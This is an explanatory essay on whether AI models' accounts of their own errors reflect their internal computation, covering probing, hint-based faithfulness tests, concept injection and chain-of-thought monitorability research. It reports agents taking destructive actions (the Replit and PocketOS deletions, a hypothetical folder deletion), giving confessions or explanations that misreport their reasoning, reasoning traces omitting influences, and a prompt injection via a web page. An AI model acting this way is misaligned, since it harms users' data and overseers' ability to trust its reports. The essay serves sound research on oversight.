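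Even when the relevant states are available, a model may explain itself without them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found several parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the result, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

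The numbers, the answer and their hidden states were all still present, but Claude gave the explanation that any reader who knew some arithmetic would have given. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such examples. Nothing in training forced the way it explains sums to match the way it does them.

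As a report of how the model got to 95, the carrying explanation does not match anything the researchers found. However, this is one sum in one fairly old model, and Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, so a carrying step could in theory have been in the part it missed. It is also unclear whether the user wanted a report of what the model did or just a method for doing the sum.

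The opposite mistake is to find information in the hidden states and assume that the model used it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3 7B, a model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of its training. Dalton trained probes, which are simple programs for extracting one fact from a model's hidden states. The probes detected whether a column of the sum had a carry coming into it about equally well at an early stage of training and in the finished model.

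If the model used this information the way a schoolchild does, changing the carry from 0 to 1 should change one digit of the answer predictably. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries by swapping the part of the hidden state that seemed to represent the carry. The predicted answer appeared in 1.6 percent of cases in the early version and 12.5 percent in the finished one. It never appeared with a cruder method that replaced the entire hidden states of eight tokens.

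Perhaps these edits were in the wrong place, or the model stores the carry in a more scattered form than the researchers assumed. Or perhaps Olmo, like Claude, doesn't add by carrying. Either way, the result is a reason for caution when using a probe to check a model's explanation. If a model says that it got a sum wrong because it forgot to carry the 1, a probe might show whether its hidden states represented the carry, but not whether the carry had anything to do with the error.

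Edits of this kind sometimes work. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude was using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

Some of the information a model uses may also be in a form it cannot report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a way to list the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Only a small part of a concept's representation corresponded to such words, a median of 6 to 7 percent. Yet swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the representation was swapped.

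In one of their tests directly relevant to explanations, Claude read a passage about past events. When it was told beforehand to predict the next word, it predicted one in the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared among the things it was ready to say. When it was told instead to state when the events took place, "past" did appear while it was reading.

In that test, the question came before the passage. A user who asks why an error happened does so afterwards, when the question can no longer influence the hidden states of the earlier text. If reasons behave like verb tenses, the model may have acted on something without putting it into a form it could report. It would then be worth asking an agent for its reasons before it acts, though the study did not set out to test that.

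Models may still sometimes consult their earlier states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that altering the states before an inserted word could change whether Claude accepted the word as its own.

### What would show that an explanation draws on the decision?

Eftekharizadeh's September 2026 paper proposes a standard of evidence for this question, using an error with a known cause as the test case. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong answer. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points.

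The models then had to explain their choice. Two of them mentioned the expert in less than 2 percent of their explanations, and the third did so in 6.4 percent. But the expert's opinion, the real cause of the choice, could still influence a model as it writes an explanation that never mentions the expert. For example, the model might defend the answer more firmly. The wording of the explanation can't settle whether this happens, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

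The paper's main argument is that researchers tend to conflate several findings. They may find that information about a cause is present in the hidden states, that a few parts of the model account for an effect, or that altering the states changes the explanation. None of these shows that the explanation depends on that particular cause. Each needs a control that removes the relevant information but otherwise keeps the procedure as similar as possible.

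| Apparent evidence | Innocent alternative | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the expert sentence's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind and layer | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones, short of the required 2 |
| Copying states from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign states would change it | States from a run in which the expert named a different option | A shift of 0.194 with the original states and 0.189 with the others |
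| A pattern in the states identifies the expert's option, and erasing the pattern changes the explanation | Erasing any pattern found in the same way would change it | A pattern fitted to scrambled labels | In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled pattern reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect |

The last of these tests is the most relevant to introspection. It edited the hidden state at the point where the model gave its answer, which the model can read through attention when it later writes the explanation. A pattern in that state identified the expert's option almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the pattern had a clear but tiny effect on the start of the explanation, about 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the expert's sentence. The control with scrambled labels showed that most of this effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. Comparison with a random pattern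 of similar shape would not have revealed this, because erasing the random pattern had a smaller effect.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. But the real edit there was roughly three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other, so its greater effect may have been due to size alone.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed test only that access is "not established" by that route, since the explanation might use the information at another layer or in another form. This caution seems right, especially because the method picked the layer where the expert's option was easiest to read. In Llama-3.2-3B that was layer 2, which is very early, close to the raw text, and probably well before the model had settled on an answer. The expert's sentence also stayed in the context window throughout, so the model could have reread it when explaining, as any other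 reader could, without using the state behind the answer.

The standard is demanding, but a weaker one would probably not be enough. To show that the PocketOS agent's claim to have "guessed" drew on the internal state that led to the deletion, someone would have to alter that state while leaving the transcript unchanged. The agent's account would then have to change to match, and clearly more than it did after a scrambled edit of the same size. This test requires access to the model's weights, so Anthropic would have to run it for Claude.

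## How far does the model's written reasoning explain an error?

Written reasoning is easier to examine than hidden states. Suppose an agent writes "this folder is a copy, so I can remove it" in its reasoning trace just before deleting a folder of photographs, but the folder turns out to be the original. That line is better evidence about the mistake than the same words in an apology an hour later.

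The line in the trace is better evidence than the apology mainly because the model wrote it before anyone had complained, so no complaint can have shaped it. An apology responds to the user's question and may simply repeat it, as the Replit agent's confession did. The line could also have influenced the deletion, since it was in the context window when the model wrote the delete command. The apology came too late to have any effect on the deletion. As long as the trace survives, an investigator can also quote the line and check where in the session it appears.

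But a trace is text, not a readout of the model's hidden states. Developers mostly train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages useful reasoning but doesn't encourage the model to list everything that influenced its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on, and adds that a faithful trace can still be wrong. Such a trace is ideal for someone investigating an error because it shows where the work went wrong, but it is difficult to tell whether a trace is faithful.

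### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so the most common test of faithfulness supplies a cause:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers record the answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint in those cases. Another model usually does the checking.

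The result is a fraction:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and 50 of the traces for those 200 answers include an acknowledgment of the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. The other 800 runs are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

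The design of the test affects how much a switch to the hinted answer proves. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on a training method for more faithful reasoning, uses only hints that point to wrong answers and only questions that the model gets right without a hint. A wrong answer then probably comes from the hint rather than the model's own confusion. The questions are also open-ended, because a model that guesses among a few options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

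Even a perfect score would not show that a trace is faithful. The test checks only whether the trace mentions the hint, and a trace that does may still leave out something else that affected the answer.

### Early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They built a bias into the prompt, for instance by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing one to an authority. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models followed the bias on a range of tasks without mentioning it in their reasoning.

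In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, like the one about the professor. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and R1 39 percent. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned them 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

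Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a hint marked the wrong answer to a medical question as correct, and the model argued at length in its trace that fish increases the risk of cancer. A user who read this trace to understand the error would probably conclude that the model didn't know the facts about fish and cancer.

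When Anthropic further trained Claude to use written reasoning on difficult maths and coding problems, acknowledgement rose at first, then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of test questions and 20 percent on another.

The models didn't need written reasoning to answer these multiple-choice quizzes. Anthropic accepts that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on. A long debugging session is perhaps more like those tasks than a quiz is.

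### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the least acknowledged type had a rate of 35.5 percent across all the models.

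Most of these rates are higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that traces have improved, because the rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, some methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

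Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If other models behaved the same way, traces would explain errors better than successes. However, the study covered only one model on 445 logic puzzles, and Anthropic's experiments with rewarded wrong answers suggest the opposite.

Agents often go wrong after reading a tool's output. The Replit agent ran its destructive commands after empty query results, and the PocketOS agent used a key from an unrelated file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a cue reaches a model affects its written reasoning. They asked 15 openly available models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and planted a cue about the user's leanings, such as whether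 the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's leanings.

Their scoring was stricter than usual. A trace can mention a preference once and then argue for it throughout, without ever stating that the preference is why. The researchers therefore counted only traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer. They also calculated how often a model adopted the preference without any such statement:

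unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue, and the decision to follow it appears in 40 percent of those answers' traces, then 30 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue with no mention of that decision in the trace.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but in some cases only because they disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

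Some of these answers may have matched the cue by coincidence, since each preference had two sides and only 43 to 58 percent of the answers counted took the cued side. The rate for tool results may therefore be low partly because the models relied on those cues less. Still, the pattern held for every model, so an agent's trace may be most likely to omit influences that arrive through tools. Someone reading the trace to find the cause of a mistake could therefore miss it.

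Real errors come without a planted cue, but contradictory answers can still reveal unfaithful reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each trace may look sensible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than the comparison, perhaps a tendency to say yes, produced at least one of the answers.

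Training can make a model more likely to acknowledge the hints it uses. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training raised the mention rate substantially. The researchers also altered the hint separately in the prompt and in the reasoning to see which had more effect on the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt came to have more effect, while the modified training made the answer depend more on how the hint was described in the reasoning. The modified training therefore changed how the model reached its answers as well as how often it mentioned the hints.

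### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, January 2026) did something similar with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent answered a question with written reasoning. The experimental software then replaced the first step of that reasoning with one that contradicted it and let the agent continue from there. Another model judged how similar the new answer was to the old one.

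| Type of question | Answer stayed essentially the same |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92 percent |
| Science | 96 percent |
| Maths | 20 percent |

In one case the agent gave almost the same answer after its first step was edited into a denial that humans cause global warming. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the reasoning is a justification for an answer the model already has from training, while in maths the answer depends much more on the steps.

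The contrast between maths and facts is plausible, because a model can recall a fact without working anything out. But the agent wrote all the later steps afresh, and Khanzadeh notes that it often spotted the contradiction and corrected it. In those cases the answer may well have followed from the corrected reasoning. The experiment shows that the first step was dispensable, but not that the whole trace was. A stricter version would make the model answer immediately after the edited step. The exact percentages also deserve little weight, because the paper describes 500 questions but an audit of 30 traces, which is too few to produce those three figures.

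According to *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a trace is weak evidence about the model's computation if editing the trace leaves the answer unchanged, and a connection is more plausible if the answer reliably changes with the edits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which probes on hidden states indicated that models sometimes settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning anyway. A model can therefore write a reason before it acts but after it has chosen the action.

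A model could not have learned in training whether one particular folder is a copy, so its reasoning about the folder may matter more than its reasoning about the climate. Khanzadeh did not test decisions like the one about the folder.

### Causes that the model never writes down

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) examined two indicators of how much an overseer can learn from a trace. The first, how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, improved as models became better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains when told to. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase this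 control, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers call both indicators imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at it, and got worse with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think. The evidence on unwritten reasoning is more consistent. The UK AI Security Institute also found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that the newest models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

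Unwritten reasoning is probably the bigger problem for explaining errors. An agent that can plan a clean-up without writing the plan down might delete the wrong folder and leave no stated reason.

Reasoning traces are still useful for supervision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring them can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A supervisor who reads "I'll skip the failing test" can step in without knowing why the model wrote it. But explaining an error requires finding its cause, which is harder to do from the same sentence.

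### What users see

Most users see no more than a summary of the trace. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the user can't tell whether the trace did.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that answers are much shorter than traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that in 55.4 percent of cases the trace acknowledged the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse almost never happened.

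### From "it wrote" to "because"

Anyone with the trace of the agent that deleted the photographs can confirm that, before the deletion, the agent wrote that the folder was a copy. With the tool log, they can also find out whether the agent had compared the folder with another one before writing this. That may be all the owner needs to prevent a repeat, for example by making the agent verify a backup before it deletes anything.

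The trace alone isn't enough to conclude that the agent deleted the folder because of that belief. Perhaps the user had asked the agent to free up space, and it would have deleted the folder whatever it had written. Or perhaps the deletion was already the likely next step, and the line about the copy was a justification for it.

An engineer could test this with reruns like those suggested for the Replit agent's empty query results, this time replacing the line that calls the folder a copy in half the runs. The replacement should be a neutral remark about the folder, because a warning such as "This folder may be the only copy" could stop even an agent that had never relied on the original line. The software should then ask for the next action immediately, before the model can write the same belief again. Until someone runs that test, an investigator can say only that the agent wrote that the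 folder was a copy and then deleted it.

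## How can introspection be told apart from inference?

An engineer can find out what caused an error by rerunning the session, but the reruns don't show whether the model explaining the error has any inside knowledge. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, who also give fluent reasons for what they do. They compared a person's explanation with the guess of someone who knew only the outward situation.

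### People explaining themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, such as those behind judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

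Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using theories they already hold about what causes what. These explanations are often correct because the real cause is often conspicuous and plausible. Someone who says a loud bang made them jump is right, but a bystander would have given the same explanation.

If this is how people explain themselves, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a study published that year. Participants read a job application from a woman called Jill and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details, such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at an interview, and asked participants how much each had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence someone. The two groups gave nearly the same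 answers. Both were fairly accurate about ratings of Jill's intelligence and mostly wrong about ratings of her other qualities.

Daryl Bem had proposed a similar idea in the 1960s, that people with weak or ambiguous inner cues infer their attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. A man who is asked whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it. On this view, an attitude may not exist until someone asks about it. This resembles Shkolnikov's guessing game, in which the models named secret choices they had never made.

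In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as scientific data. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during a task, but not the processes that brought it to their attention. A chess player can name the move she is considering without knowing why it occurred to her. If someone asks her about the move an hour later, her answer may mix memory with inference.

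Other critics attacked the evidence. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the Jill experiment, they found clear signs that participants had access to their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted, and that comparing participants with observers is a flawed test.

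The last objection matters most for chatbots. If a participant and an observer give the same explanation, the participant may have relied on a general theory, but she may also have had access to a cause that the observer guessed. Their agreement therefore can't prove that she lacked access. Correctly naming causes that observers miss would be better evidence that a participant has access.

### One case, four definitions

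Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection in a language model. Much of the argument has been about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's score for every token by the temperature, T, before it converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(score of i / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

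If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1. This rises to 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at 2. Low temperatures therefore produce predictable text and high ones stranger text, but the model's input does not include the temperature setting.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their own sampling temperature. With the simplest question, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature. At a low setting, when the question explained that it had one, the model reasoned that its recent answers had been consistent and accurate, so its temperature was probably low. At a high setting, the same question produced a rambling answer and no accurate estimate. The researchers had more success when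 they first asked for a short sentence about elephants and then for an estimate based on that sentence.

They consider a correct estimate of the temperature a minimal case of introspection. Under their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affects the sentence, and the sentence affects the estimate. They reject Gemini's account of how it composed a poem about elephants. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. It was most likely imitating human writers.

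Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Some definitions of introspection require privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which you can notice in yourself without any outward evidence, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them. Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or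 less. The definition limits computation because an outsider with enough computing power could analyse the hidden states directly. A model could still qualify if it got the same information with much less computation.

Song and colleagues then tested how two GPT and two Gemini models report their own temperature. At temperatures from 0 to 2, they asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or one of no specified style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models' reports depended mostly on the style of the text. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

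In a second study, each model judged whether sentences that it or another model had written were generated at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. Models were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models that saw the same request and sentence, and neither did better than chance, so there was no sign of privileged access. Temperature is a hard test, though, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. A model might notice that its sentence contains tokens it would have considered unlikely, but it has no more direct evidence of the setting. The result therefore doesn't rule out access to other states.

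Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, uses four criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** this influence does not run through the model's own output. A model that reads its strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it fails here.
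- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered something about its own state before it reports it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it may only have given in to an impulse.

Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access: the report must use something about the hidden states that the input alone doesn't reveal. The second is that the report must come from a second-order representation, a state about another of the model's states. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain a description of its own data, whereas ordinary programs only use their data. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses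 its hidden states, but nobody would call that introspection.

| Definition | What it requires | Does a correct temperature estimate qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report with a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Greater reliability than an outsider could achieve at the same or lower computing cost | No, because other models did as well |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | No, because the estimate relies on the model's own sentence |
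| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a second-order representation | No, because it already fails on privileged access |

### The outside-reader comparison

The definition from Song and colleagues can be turned into a measurement:

self-access advantage = accuracy of the self-report − best accuracy of an outsider with the same transcript and no greater computing cost

Suppose researchers plant a known cause in each of 100 errors. The model that made the errors identifies 70 of the causes, and the best outsider they test identifies 68. The model's advantage is two percentage points, so most of its success can be explained without special access. If the researchers had tested only a weaker outsider that identified 50 causes, they would have measured an advantage of 20 points. They can never be certain that they have found the best possible outsider, so the measured advantage may be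 too high.

A simple classifier that sees only the input can be enough to overturn a result that seemed to show introspection. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to patterns in a model's hidden states, showed the model some of the labelled sentences, and had it predict the labels of new ones. The model did better than chance, but it could have done so without monitoring its own states, because the labels also depended on what the sentences said. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the model's layers process them, and these matched or beat the model at predicting one kind of label. When they broke the connection between another kind of label and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

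Researchers usually choose a different model as the outsider, because a copy of the same model could recompute the same hidden states and should explain the error equally well.

The comparison works only if someone knows what caused the error. Nobody has publicly established why the agent chose that command in the PocketOS deletion, so comparing its explanation with a second model's would show only whether the two agreed.

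### Planting a thought

Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers choose the internal state themselves. They first record a model's hidden states while it processes a request about something, such as bread. From these they subtract the average hidden states for similar requests about other words. The result is a list of numbers called a concept vector, which roughly represents bread. They can then add it to the hidden states while the model processes an unrelated text:

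new hidden state = original hidden state + strength × concept vector

The transcript doesn't change, so an outside reader has no way of knowing about the injection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts into them, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. In one example, the injected vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection by reading its own answer.

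Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials, even with the best injection layer and strength. The models Anthropic offered to customers raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their successes were not random guesses.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the models more likely to say yes. The same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model might also have claimed to notice a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept. To test this, one version of the experiment let the model talk about any concept if it noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials.

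Only some of what the models said in these trials has this support. Opus 4.1 described the shouting thought as "overly intense", but the experiment confirmed only that there was an injection and roughly what it was about. Lindsey warns that the rest may be embellishment. A chatbot's account of an error can also mix supported claims with embellishment, and the embellishment is usually what makes the account sound like a personal experience.

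The experiment also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20 percent of the time without injections and 42 percent with them, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

### Noticing something and guessing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the trials that had none (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At its best layer, Qwen reported 53.9 percent of injections, counting only intelligible answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer.

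About three quarters of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, though it made up only 21.3 percent of the total. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect a model injected with "ambulance" to guess something like "hospital" more often than "apple".

The wrong guesses also came early, typically about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones could take around 43 words. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On their account, a correct guess appears later because the continuing injection makes the model more likely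 to talk about the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened but make up the details.

Some of the yes answers had nothing to do with noticing an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether another model had received one. Even in the setting where it performed best, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the researchers still believe it has a limited ability to introspect.

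*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how this ability works, mostly in Google's Gemma3-27B. By default, one group of the model's internal features promotes the answer "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this group, so the model can answer "yes". The parts that name the concept are largely separate and lie in later layers.

This arrangement also means a model may notice more than it reports. When researchers removed a pattern in Gemma's hidden states that is linked to refusing requests, the model reported 63.8 percent of injections instead of 10.8 percent, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3 percent. A chatbot's denial that it noticed anything odd is therefore weak evidence that nothing odd happened.

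If a model explaining an error has the same limitation, it might have real evidence that something went wrong while it was working, but have to guess what the problem was. "Something seemed off when I ran that command" would then deserve more trust than "I confused the two servers". Nobody has shown this for ordinary errors, which may not disturb a model's hidden states the way an injection does.

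### Removing the thought before asking

A user who asks about an error is asking about a past state of the model, but in Lindsey's main experiment the injection was still active while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) came closer to the user's situation in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The model could detect it only through the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, which is also how it might access the states behind an earlier mistake.

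Without further explanation, the injection raised the probability of yes only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

But the effect of prompts varied widely between models. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B much less accurate, largely because its false alarm rate rose to 97 percent. An injection also changed Qwen's answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in some cases changed them more than it changed the answers about the injection.

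In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. The order changed each time, so a bias toward saying the word "truth" would not by itself produce the right number. The researchers estimated the model's choice from the hidden states of a late layer. With the most informative prompt, these states provided 1.66 bits of information about the concept. Identifying it correctly every time would take 3.17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of nine. The estimated choice was almost always correct for programming but never for cats or bread.

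This shows that information about an earlier state can survive and affect what the model does later. Lederman and Mahowald object that information can survive without the model recognising it as its own earlier state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model can report which concept someone injected.

### When a strange prompt passes for an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised a more basic problem in May 2026. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in exactly the trials where someone had tampered with it, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have given the same answers as one that could detect tampering.

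To separate introspection from inference, Singh and colleagues added trials with a strange prompt and no injection. In this "gaslight" condition, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. A model that can recognise interference with its hidden states should report an injection when there is one, but not when it has only read an odd instruction.

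The first test used the original choice between an injection and no injection. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B seldom raised false alarms in ordinary trials and detected a fair share of the injections. But they also often reported an injection after the strange prompt. This alone is only weak evidence against them, since neither option let them identify the prompt as the problem.

The researchers then added that option, making three. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given two options, but it also failed with three. The models' success in the original experiment may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Lindsey had already suggested a mechanism of this kind.

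The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and those models might have passed. They conclude that the existing experiments don't establish that the open models can introspect, but they don't claim that the models can't. They add that a model could pass their test by using a simple detector, without any representation of its own states.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have since replied that a strange prompt also changes a model's hidden states. If the model mistakes this change for an injection, it may have correctly detected an unusual state and been wrong only about its source. This is a good reply on the question of whether the model has access to its hidden states, but they have not tested whether their own model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

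When something goes wrong, a user often wants to know what caused it. Suppose an agent deletes a file after reading a web page that contains a hidden instruction to do so. If the agent says "something interfered with my reasoning," it might be reporting a real disturbance, but the user needs to know that the web page caused it. Anyone can find the instruction in the transcript, so here ordinary reading gives a better answer than vague introspection.

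### What a user needs from an explanation

A user who wants to know why an error occurred mainly needs the explanation to be accurate and grounded. An agent whose explanations aren't grounded might blame every deletion on confusing two folders. It would be right whenever that was the cause, but its explanation wouldn't help the user tell which cases those were.

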